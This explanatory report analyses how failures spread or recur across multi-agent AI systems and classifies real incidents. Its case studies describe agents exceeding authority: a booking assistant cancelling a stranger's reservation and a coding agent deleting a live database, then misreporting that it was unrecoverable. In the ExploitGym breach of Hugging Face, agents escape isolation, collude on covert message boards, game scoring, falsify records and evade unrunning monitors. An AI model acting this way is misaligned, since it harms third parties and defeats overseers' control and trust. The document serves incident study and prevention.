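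A shared component can fail everywhere without agents exchanging messages, as in the earlier example of the faulty update at 300 firms. Even without an update, a shared model can fail everywhere if a type of case arises that it handles badly. Agents can share a flaw even if their jobs look different. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents build portfolios by different methods and another acts as chief investment officer. If they all use the same language model, the apparent diversification could turn into "a single hidden bet". The risk lies mainly in how the agents judge each other's work, because conventional software does the portfolio calculations.

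In a feedback loop, an agent's output returns to it as input after other agents have reacted. Each round multiplies the change by some factor. For the two rival pricing agents described earlier, a factor of 1.029 was enough to nearly double a price. A factor of 0.9 would shrink a $10 disturbance to about $3.50 in ten rounds. Loops can also distort meaning. Bisconti and colleagues describe agents that paraphrase each other until they no longer use a key term in the same sense, although a person reading the exchange may not notice the shift.

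Agents can also exhaust a resource that all of them need. Suppose a company's agents send 900 requests a minute to a database that can normally answer 1,000. The database slows to 800, so 100 requests go unanswered in the first minute. If the agents send two new requests for each unanswered one, the database receives 1,100 requests in the second minute and leaves 300 unanswered. It returns to full speed in the third minute but receives 1,500 requests, and the load keeps growing. The two-minute slowdown has become an outage, even though each agent followed a plausible instruction to retry. If the agents had sent only one new request for each unanswered one, the backlog would have cleared within two minutes of the recovery.

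### Estimating the size of a cascade

The key number for a cascade is R, the average number of other agents that each faulty agent makes faulty. Epidemiologists use the same idea for infectious diseases.

R = number of agents each faulty agent feeds × chance that each accepts the fault

If each agent feeds four others and each recipient has a 20% chance of accepting a false statement, R is 4 × 0.2, or 0.8. The first faulty agent causes 0.8 further failures on average, those cause 0.64, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the expected total, including the first agent, is:

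1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

For an R of 0.8, this gives 5 agents. The table shows how the result changes with the chance of acceptance.

| Agents fed | Chance of acceptance | R | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 30% | 1.2 | Limited only by the size of the system |
| 4 | 15%, after a check halves 30% | 0.6 | 2.5 |

At 30%, a cascade can spread through the whole system, but about 60% of cascades would die out by chance, including the 24% in which the first agent convinces no others. Three in a row would die out about one time in five, so a few harmless incidents do not prove that R is below 1. The total number of agents affected also varies widely around the expected 5. With an R of 0.8, 41% of faults never leave the first agent, while a few reach far more than five agents.

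The calculation assumes that every agent feeds the same number of others, and that every recipient has the same chance of accepting the fault, independently of the rest. It also assumes that each faulty agent passes the fault on once, only to agents the fault has not reached before, and that nobody corrects the faulty agents in the meantime. The assumption about new recipients fails in a small team. In a group of twelve refund agents, a growing cascade would quickly reach agents that already hold the false statement or have rejected it.

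The estimate is also very sensitive to the acceptance rate when R is close to 1. Raising the rate from 20% to 22.5% increases the expected total from 5 agents to 10, and raising it to 24% increases the total to 25. If a tester sees ten acceptances in fifty trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. With four recipients, that puts R between about 0.45 and 1.3, so the tester can't yet tell whether a cascade would fade or grow.

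### Experiments on links and layout

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, tested how the number of links between agents affects the spread of a false answer. They set up six agents running Grok-4.3, gave one a false answer to a fictional question and had it report that answer to its neighbours. Over 36 questions, an average of 0.67 neighbours accepted the false answer when each agent had two links, 1.33 with four links and 1.67 with five. The share that accepted it was one third in every layout, so the increase came entirely from the extra links.

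This result confirms the arithmetic but does not show how easily agents mislead each other in practice. Each agent saw a reliability score for its own information and another for the neighbour's report. In all 420 decisions, the model chose the answer with the higher score, or said it was unsure when the scores were equal. The neighbour's report had the higher score for two of the six agents, so the acceptance rate was fixed at one third.

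The experiment also shows how a small network limits a cascade. When every agent had five links, the first one reached all the others immediately, so there were no more agents to reach. On the 12 questions that the researchers followed to the end, a third of the other agents accepted the false answer and it spread no further, even though the first agent had convinced more than one of them.

The same researchers simulated networks of 32 agents and counted an outbreak whenever a fault took hold in at least seven. In one set of simulations, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs when R was 0.64 and in 19.6% when it was 1.2. The risk therefore rises gradually with R, and R = 1 is a less exact boundary in a small system than in the formula.

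Removing links lowers R, but it also leaves agents with fewer opinions to compare. Niu and colleagues considered agents whose independent answers are right 65% of the time. Each would need to hear from 16 others for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. In their 32-agent example, every network with that many links per agent has an R of at least 1 once agents accept about 52% of the false claims they receive. No layout would then both reach 90% accuracy and prevent growing cascades. The calculation assumes independent answers, so agents that share mistakes would need more links or might never reach 90%.

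The result also depends on whether agents send more messages when they have more recipients. If each agent divides a fixed number of messages among its recipients, adding recipients weakens each link and leaves R unchanged. To estimate R, an assessor therefore needs both a diagram of the links and the volume of messages each agent sends along them.

### Where a fault starts

An average R can be misleading when some agents are much better connected than others. Xie and colleagues put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions and tracked its spread in six agent frameworks. It reached every agent in five of them, including some frameworks with reviewer or quality-assurance roles. In the two frameworks where a central agent coordinated the others, an error that started in the central agent reached every agent, but one that started in an outer agent reached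 only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

These figures probably overstate how far an ordinary mistake would spread, because an agent is more likely to follow its instructions than a colleague's remark. In separate tests that placed false claims in messages and other ordinary inputs, undisguised claims rarely affected the final result, while disguised ones usually did. The chance that an agent accepts a false claim therefore depends on the claim as well as the agent, so a rate measured with one kind of error may not apply to another.

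Another limit of the formula is that an R below 1 keeps a cascade small only in a system much larger than the expected total. In a chain, each agent feeds only one other, so R can never be above 1. For one chain layout, Xie and colleagues estimated a 92% chance that an error would pass from one agent to the next, which gives an R of 0.92. In an endless chain, the error would reach an expected total of 12.5 agents. A shorter chain can end before the error dies out, and in this case the error reached 92% of the agents.

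Later corrections also leave more to clean up. A correction at the second step left one round of false material, while a correction at the sixth step left 3.9 rounds. By then, other agents had used the error in their own work, so correcting the original statement was no longer enough.

### Can better formulas predict spread?

Adding layout details to the formula does not always improve the estimate much. *ValueFlow* (2026) measured how a change in the values expressed by one agent affected the outputs of others. Its predictor combined how susceptible agents were to influence, what share of the final outputs the changed agent could reach, and how many other agents fed into it, but left about 88% of the variation unexplained. The most affected output changed 2.4 times as much as the average one, so an average could hide where monitoring was most needed. These results concern values, and factual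 errors may spread differently.

*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) estimates the effect of each actual exchange instead of assuming that errors spread steadily. In its model, a message can raise or lower the receiver's risk of error, depending partly on whether the sender was right. Information about the exchanges generally improved predictions in three layouts, but the benefit depended on the layout, the data and how much evidence the receiver already had. For instance, an agent with a reliable database may be less affected by another agent's mistake than one with nothing to check it against.

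Another approach is to test agents separately and combine the results. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared normal runs with runs with an inserted error. They measured how much each agent's input changed and how much its output changed in response, then multiplied these effects along the sequence of agents. The method ranked situations by how strongly errors would spread, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking. A direct estimate from the original error to the final output had a correlation of 0.47.

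The method was better at ranking situations than at predicting the size of the effect. Across ten subject areas, the ranking correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and the average error in predicted size ranged from 0.02 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tests used three Qwen models, one from 2024, and mostly involved answering questions. A company could use such a method to decide which agents to protect first, but should not treat the output as a forecast of losses.

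Some published figures for "error amplification" do not measure R. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and layout, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It reports amplification of 17.2 times for agents that work separately and 4.4 times for agents with a central coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the amount of text the agents processed. The multi-agent systems failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The amplification figures also had no statistically significant link to performance after the researchers controlled for other factors.

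The figure of 17.2 cannot describe a cascade between agents, because the agents worked separately and never exchanged messages. Software joined their answers without checking them. Using 17.2 as R would greatly exaggerate the spread.

### Estimating a common-cause failure

R doesn't apply when agents fail together without passing anything on. Consider 100 agents that each fail on 1% of days, so that one fails per day on average. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰. Ten or more would fail on the same day only about once in 13 million days.

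Now suppose that a tenth of each agent's failure probability comes from one shared cause, such as an outage at the model's supplier, and the rest is still independent. All 100 agents would then fail together about once in 1,000 days. The average would barely change, from 1 failure a day to 0.999, so a dashboard that showed only averages would not reveal the shared cause.

A short record may also miss the shared cause. The chance that a year passes without such a day is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. A company could therefore run the agents for a year, see one failure on a typical day and wrongly conclude that a spare agent will always be available.

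The calculation assumes that the shared cause always affects every agent, which is true of some outages but not of most flaws. For example, a model that misreads dates will cause failures only in agents that have to read dates. The "tenth" is also an illustration. A company has to estimate its own figure from shared suppliers, past outages and tests, and that estimate may be very uncertain.

A fault in a shared input can do much more damage than a fault in one agent's input. Yu and colleagues tested this by inserting errors into either an input that all the agents used or the input of a single agent. Across six ways of organising the agents, the shared error lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the single-agent error lowered it by about 2 to 4. The largest model was the most accurate without errors but still lost 21 to 33 points when the error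 was in the shared input.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Companies often try to reduce the risk from a shared model by adding a different one. This works only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards. The 60% agreement on wrong answers mentioned earlier comes from the smaller leaderboard, which had 71 models, and compares with 33% by chance. On the larger one, which had 349 models, agreement was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

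Models from the same company tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes may be common to all of them.

The researchers also simulated a job market to show how this could affect people. Each of 20 firms interviewed its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so shared error may not explain all of the difference.

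One way to express shared error is to ask how many independent opinions a group is worth. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always fail together, the estimate is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences were related. The correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. As in the calculation with 100 agents, average error rates do not show how often all the models fail together.

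Three other studies found similar overlap on different tasks. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check labels for online shopping. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested forecasting agents on 50 questions, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The table shows the formula's results for all four studies.

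| Study | Group | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 judges from 7 model families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | 10 forecasters using the same model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| The same study | 10 forecasters using different models | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 forecasters from different companies | 0.77 | 1.2 |

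The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tasks differ, and so do the errors measured, which include wrong labels and inaccurate forecasts. Difficult questions can also make independent judges fail together. Kohli allowed for this by comparing items on which people disagreed to a similar extent, and found that difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main set of questions. Several of the models, including GPT-4o, are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

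### Do checking agents and diversity help?

Shared errors weaken a check even when the checker is accurate. Suppose a worker agent and a checking agent are each wrong in 10% of cases, and the checker approves a wrong answer whenever it would have made a mistake itself. The checker misses 10% of the worker's mistakes if their errors are independent, but about 45% if their errors have a correlation of 0.39.

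For a cascade with an R of 1.2, an independent checker would lower R to 0.12, while the correlated one would lower it to 0.54. Either would stop the cascade from growing, but the expected total would be 2.2 agents with the correlated checker, compared with 1.1 with the independent one.

Experiments confirm that models can be poor judges of mistakes they share. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, and found that this overrated models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company. In tests by Xie and colleagues, agents with reviewer roles also failed to stop the outdated notice in some frameworks.

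The same researchers tested defences by inserting false claims and counting how often the final result was free of them. When agents only reviewed their own work, 32% of results were clean. Adding a separate layer of software that enforced corrections raised this to between 89% and 94%, depending on how much it checked. The software split each message into individual claims, compared them with confirmed facts and returned any that contradicted those facts to the sender for correction. The strictest version processed about 2.7 times as much text per successful task as the fastest.

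In a version that detected false claims but did not block them or send them back, 3.1% of results were clean, barely more than the 2.2% with no defence. A company that adds a checking agent should therefore find out whether messages still go through after the agent objects to them. If they do, the objections may have almost no effect on R.

Making panels of judges more diverse has had mixed results. The panel of 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* beat every individual judge, despite being equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family increased diversity more than adding a new set of instructions. But Kohli's panel of nine was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member on one set of questions, and 6.5 points less accurate on another.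 More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

A market with ten copies of one forecasting model was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The margin of error was about five percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance, but the nine extra agents brought no visible benefit.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting companies or model families can overstate how diverse a group of models is, and that an audit should test whether the models fail in the same cases. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning did not reduce shared failures once the study accounted for similarity in how the models generated those answers.

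Models that start out different can also become more alike by talking to each other. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) therefore compares agents in a network with the same agents working alone for the same number of rounds. This separates the influence of other agents from changes that would have happened anyway. Testing models in isolation may underestimate how often they agree on a mistake once they can see each other's answers. This is a good reason to have a checker record its own answer before it sees the others.

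Bisconti and colleagues warn that supervisory agents can fail together too, and recommend different sources of oversight with separate authority. Their argument is theoretical. One practical option is a check that does not depend on a language model. An ordinary program that blocks cash refunds for sale items would not share the refund agents' misreading of the policy, though it could contain an error of its own.

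### Evidence from deployed systems

Laboratory evidence for shared errors is much stronger than evidence of their effects in everyday use. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that empirical evidence of correlated failures in deployed systems "remains limited". Their table of documented reliability problems gives only one multi-agent example, in which agents mismanaged a shared resource because their individual incentives conflicted with the common good.

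Most of the experiments above appeared later, but they do not close this gap. They give models the same questions and count shared mistakes. Deployed agents receive different cases at different times, so a shared weakness may cause scattered errors instead of one large failure. But a faulty update or a supplier outage can affect many agents at once, even if their answers showed little correlation in a test. An error correlation of 0.39 therefore cannot be converted into outages per year.

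In July 2026, OpenAI agents overcame their isolation. This case, which is more recent than these experiments and separate from them, shows that a cascade could reach further than a diagram suggests, but it doesn't establish how often a flaw in a shared model makes agents at different companies fail together.

That rate is hard to measure because each company usually sees only its own failures. Suppliers can more easily compare when errors occur across customers, but they would need to know which outputs were wrong, and customers may not report this. Until records of these errors exist, a company can calculate what would happen under several assumed rates, but it should not present any of them as observed.

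## Classifying real incidents

Most knowledge of agent failures outside the laboratory comes from accounts of single incidents. These accounts rarely answer the five questions directly. A company describes what it repaired, a victim describes what appeared in its own logs, and a newspaper describes what surprised people. An assessor has to work out what happened from these accounts before choosing a label.

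### From a report to a label

Six steps are enough for most cases:

1. Fix the system boundary. List the agents, tools, suppliers and outside parties that count as part of the system, and note the widest boundary the evidence allows.
2. Build a timeline. Give each entry a date and a source, and mark whether a log recorded it or somebody inferred it.
3. Record the cause, event, path and impact as separate entries.
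4. Answer the five questions and derive the label for the path from them.
5. Add the categories of outside frameworks, such as OWASP's codes.
6. List what is unknown, and say which missing fact would change the label.

Assessors assign the framework codes late in the process because someone who starts with "rogue agent" will tend to look for evidence of one and may never ask how many agents failed.

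The table applies the procedure to four incidents. The OWASP codes are this classification's own unless the text says otherwise.

| | Gym booking, August 2026 | Replit, July 2025 | OpenClaw, early 2026 | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the fault arise, and where did the harm land? | In one assistant; with another gym customer | In one coding agent; with the customer using it | In add-ons and insecure installations; with their users | In many agents with similar training; at Hugging Face and OpenAI |
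| Did the fault cross between agents? | No | No | Not necessarily | Yes, through message boards |
| Would repairing one agent have prevented it? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Could the same cause strike others at the same time? | Yes, where the same booking flaw exists | Yes, on the same platform | Yes | Yes |
| Can one operator stop it? | Yes, the user | Yes, Replit | No, many users have to act | Yes, OpenAI |
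| Path | Local | Local | Risk factor; common-cause once an add-on harms several users | Cascade with a common-cause origin |
| OWASP codes | ASI02, perhaps ASI03 | ASI10, perhaps ASI02 | ASI04 for the add-ons | ASI10 and ASI08, with ASI03 |
| Joint agencies' groups | Behaviour | Behaviour; design and configuration | Structural; design and configuration | All five |

### The assistant that cancelled a stranger's booking

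On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man named Andrew, whose AI assistant handled his gym bookings. The assistant found a flaw in the gym's software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the rules allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and according to Android Authority he asked whether the assistant could move him up. It tested whether it could cancel other people's reservations and removed the person in first place. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the message it then sent Andrew, "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already". The assistant could not undo the cancellation.

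The cause has two parts. The assistant treated a question as permission to experiment on a real customer's booking, and the booking software did not check who was allowed to cancel what. The event is an unauthorised cancellation, and the impact is that one person lost their place.

This failure is local, not a cascade from the gym's faulty software to the assistant. The flaw let the assistant act on other people's bookings but did not make it malfunction, and the assistant did not cause any other agent to fail. The failure would not have happened if the assistant had asked before touching those bookings. The flaw should still be recorded as a risk factor, because any other customer's assistant could find it too.

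ASD (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's notice on the incident, supports this classification by linking the incident to goal misalignment and unintended behaviour, which are in the joint guidance's behaviour group. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) gives the notice's more specific term, "specification gaming", which is achieving an objective in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. In OWASP's list, ASI02 fits best because the assistant used a working booking interface harmfully. ASI03 is also defensible because the assistant used authority that neither it nor Andrew should have had over a stranger's booking.

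The incident database entry *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (OECD, 2026) describes the case differently, stating that someone "used and misused" the AI system to exploit a vulnerability. "Misused" suggests that the user was responsible, whereas ASD stresses that the user had not explicitly approved the action. The path is local under both descriptions, but a researcher counting cases of deliberate misuse would include the incident under OECD's and exclude it under ASD's.

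The gym's server logs would establish facts that the assistant's own message cannot, such as exactly which bookings it changed. If investigators found that several customers' assistants had used the same flaw, the incident would need a new label.

### The Replit agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts software development online. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it ran commands that deleted the application's live production database, which held real records. It then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from production ones.

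Only one agent failed, so the path is local. The loss was alarming, but a failure can be serious without being systemic. The timeline should list the false statement about recovery separately, because it could have made a temporary loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it.

ASI10 (rogue agents) fits this incident, since Sotiropoulos's example of that code is almost the same case. An assessor who looks only at the harmful command might choose ASI02. In the agencies' scheme, ignoring the instruction to stop is a behaviour risk, while letting a development agent write to live data is a design and configuration risk. The design and configuration description is more useful for preventing a repeat. Better training might make the agent obey more often, but separate databases limit the damage when it doesn't. This description also identifies a shared risk factor, since other customers' agents worked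 on the same platform.

The recorded cause also depends partly on who supplies the account. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, cites a Financial Times report that in December 2025 an engineer at Amazon let the company's coding assistant, Kiro, try to resolve an issue on its own, which disrupted a cost-analysis service for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the problem came from "a misconfigured role" and could have happened to any developer. An assessor would file the newspaper's version under behaviour, and Amazon's under privilege or design and configuration. Neither version involves a second agent, so the assessor can classify the failure as local while the cause remains in dispute.

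### OpenClaw: when is a shared component a failure?

OpenClaw is open-source software that lets people run an AI agent on their own computer, with access to their files, messages and accounts. Users can extend it with add-ons from a public marketplace. In early 2026, security researchers found that attackers had uploaded hundreds of malicious add-ons, some designed to steal passwords. Researchers also found many installations that anyone on the internet could reach.

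This contains at least three different situations, though news coverage often treated it as one incident. A malicious add-on that nobody has installed is a risk factor. It causes a local failure if it steals one person's password and a common-cause failure if it steals passwords from many people. Likewise, an exposed installation is a risk factor until somebody exploits it. Similar exposures have a common cause if they come from an insecure default setting, but not if they come from users' separate mistakes.

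As with the faulty update at 300 firms, each victim's report would look local. Only the marketplace, or a researcher who compares many victims, can see that the same add-on caused the harm. The marketplace can withdraw the add-on for new users, but people who have already installed it must remove it and change their passwords themselves.

ASI04 fits the add-ons well because they are malicious external components, but it does not fit the exposed installations, which are mostly an ordinary configuration problem. The agencies would put the add-ons under structural risks, which include malicious tools, and the exposed installations under design and configuration.

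Failures on a shared platform can still be local, as in two cases where the failure stayed within one agent. The gym assistant was an OpenClaw agent, according to Android Authority, but the case involved no malicious add-on. ICAEW describes another user, Yue, who had to switch off her computer to stop an agent working through her inbox. She had tested it on a small dummy inbox, but the real one was so large that the agent lost its original instruction.

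### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Some instead broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

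The choice of boundary matters more than usual in this incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face's later timeline attributed about 17,600 reconstructed actions to "an autonomous AI agent" driven by several OpenAI models. That was a reasonable description of what Hugging Face could see. METR, which had access to OpenAI's records, counted about 700 agents in the attack. An assessor with only Hugging Face's logs could have recorded one misbehaving agent, so the boundary has to include OpenAI's test runs and the services they shared.

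OpenAI's technical report is the main source for events before 8 July and after 13 July, and METR's investigation is the main one for the days between.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in an internal store of software packages, asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and unauthorised internet access |
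| 27 June | Security staff trace suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but advise that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Agents overload the package store; OpenAI rebuilds it, which clears the messages, and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards |
| 11 July | One agent finds a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and hundreds of others join the attack |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at the same moment for unknown reasons |
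| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the activity; it stops the tests and connects them to the break-in |

Even careful accounts of an incident can differ on dates, so each date needs a source. METR says the switch to a fresh package store happened on 6 July, while the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the rebuild under 8 July. This difference does not change how the incident is classified.

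#### Scale and coordination

About 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used the board. But most agents that found the board went along with the group. METR examined 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% soon took part.

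The agents divided up the work, reserved shared resources and developed rules for vetoing each other's plans. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Some agents took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the rest. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

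The agents coordinated imperfectly, overwriting each other's work and ignoring requests to pause. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when none answered. Some agents refused on ethical grounds to join the attack.

#### What caused it

Many agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of ExploitGym's 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat, and most of them soon had the correct flag. They kept going because they believed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version did not check how agents obtained the flag, so they could have submitted it days earlier.

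The training of the main model probably contributed. In a later review, OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind that model, agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and serious unauthorised communication had increased. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards, which made it more likely to recur.

Training alone does not explain what happened, because the environment also let the agents act on these tendencies. Agents that were meant to be isolated shared a package store, and OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses in its products. On a test devised afterwards, the production version's instructions and software reduced the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

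#### Containment failure, shared-training failure or emergent failure?

The breach was a containment failure, since agents left an environment that OpenAI had built to hold them. But that term describes which control failed, not how the fault spread. Other controls also failed. OpenAI's monitors of the agents' reasoning were not running on these tests, and the company says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes another control, incident response, in its title. These descriptions are compatible, and an incident record should list failed controls on a separate line from the path the fault took, so that both are recorded.

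The case for a shared-training failure rests partly on what happened after OpenAI tried to stop the agents from communicating. In early July, OpenAI cleared the message board, removed exposed credentials and blocked a known route to higher privileges. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to communicate. About five hours later, an agent that did not know about this channel created the main board, so removing either agent would probably not have prevented the communication. A shared cause is the most likely explanation when separate agents reinvent the same forbidden behaviour, and about 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal model. But they also shared the impossible tasks and the package store, so training is not the only possible shared cause. The evidence about training comes from OpenAI itself, because METR's investigation did not cover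 how the behaviour arose.

A common cause explains why many agents were looking for ways to cheat, but not why hundreds of them targeted the same company within hours. The messages between agents help explain this. Roughly 20% of the agents on the board were involved in activity against Hugging Face before one agent's method of extracting data was confirmed, and over 90% joined afterwards. Agents passed on credentials, methods and goals. In one exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that it should not run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. This is a cascade because a fault spread from one agent to another.

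Whether the failure was also emergent depends on how strictly one uses the word. The group had abilities that its members lacked, and no agent had been assigned to attack Hugging Face, which fits the risk factor that Hammond and colleagues call "emergent agency". In the strict sense, however, a failure is emergent only if no agent is individually at fault, as with the two pricing agents that drove up a price without breaking any rule. This failure was not emergent in that sense, because the agents were individually at fault. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and many noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

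The best short label is "cascade with a common-cause origin". If later evidence showed that training played no part, the "common-cause" part would depend on the tasks and the environment. "Cascade" would still apply because it depends on the messages.

#### Where the frameworks disagree

ASI10 applies to the collusion, ASI08 to the spread and ASI03 to the stolen and shared credentials. ASI07, insecure communication between agents, is a poor fit, even though the board offered no reliable way to verify who had written a message. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, the agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. Signing is a standard defence for ASI07, but here it made an unauthorised group better organised, so the right fix was to close the channel.

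All five of the agencies' risk groups apply. Agents gamed their task (behaviour), influenced each other through connected systems (structural), used excessive access (privilege) and exploited a badly separated environment (design and configuration). They also experimented with falsifying their own records (accountability). Selecting every group doesn't help much to set priorities, but the agencies did expect such combinations. In a passage of their guidance quoted by ASIS International, they warn that these risks "can interact in unpredictable ways".

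The news site CyberScoop summarised OpenAI's findings as "a systemic failure of alignment and security". Here "systemic" seems to mean that many parts of an organisation's defences failed. The incident was also systemic in the engineering sense, but the headline alone doesn't show that.

#### How firm the evidence is

METR had unusually rich evidence, with about 1,300 records of agent runs that captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. However, most of these records were so long that METR relied on AI agents to read them. These reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that took part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it. About 7% of the records contained actions the original agents had falsified, though every example METR found was a small and obvious test.

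These weaknesses affect the percentages more than the classification. Even if METR had miscounted the attackers by a hundred, hundreds of agents would still have acted on each other's messages. The weaknesses matter more for claims about motives, which depend on how someone selected and interpreted short passages of reasoning.

### What OWASP's incident data can show

Individual cases cannot show which failures are common, so OWASP has started to use larger collections of incidents. Earlier editions of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which is separate from its list for agents, relied on expert judgement alone. For the edition published in August 2026, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents, according to its co-chair, Steve Wilson, in an article by the security company ReversingLabs. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for the project's classifiers to sort.

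The announcement by OWASP (2026) and OWASP's download page refer only to "thousands of real-world AI security incidents", so the two totals are best attributed to Wilson. The incident evidence reportedly counted for about 25% of the ranking, but neither page gives a weight, so that figure is best treated as unconfirmed.

The weight matters because expert ratings can differ from scores based on incident records. Suppose one risk scores 10 out of 10 with experts and 2 in the records, while a second scores 7 with experts and 9 in the records. If the records count for 25%, the first risk ranks higher, with 8 points against 7.5. If both count equally, the second ranks higher, with 8 points against 6. The real list has a similar mismatch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection kept first place although relatively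 few recorded incidents involved it. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement, says that expert ratings and records matched most clearly on excessive agency, which ranks third.

The experts could still be right despite the low count, because victims may not notice that hidden text steered their agent and may record the result as a data leak. The experts might also be giving too much weight to attacks that are easy to demonstrate. The data alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

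The 6,639 records also cannot show how many agent failures are systemic, because their total has no consistent unit. Records from public vulnerability databases usually describe a flaw in a product, however many users it affected, while those from a database of harms caused by AI describe something that happened to someone.

Smaller collections have a similar problem. Claw Times reports that an OWASP round-up for early 2026 covers eight incidents, including a breach of Mexican government agencies by attackers who used Claude to automate their work. The breach was a serious misuse of AI, but people directed it, so it would not belong in a count of agents that failed on their own.

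### Why records hide systemic failures

Under-reporting can hide the shared cause of a common-cause failure, as well as reduce the number of incidents on record. In the earlier example, a faulty update reached 300 firms. If each firm has a 1% chance of filing a public report, and half of the reports name the model version, the expected number of reports that name it is 300 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 1.5. A reader needs at least two such reports to suspect a shared cause, and the chance of getting fewer than two is about 56%. More often than not, a failure that should be among the largest in the database would appear as a few unrelated local ones, or not at all.

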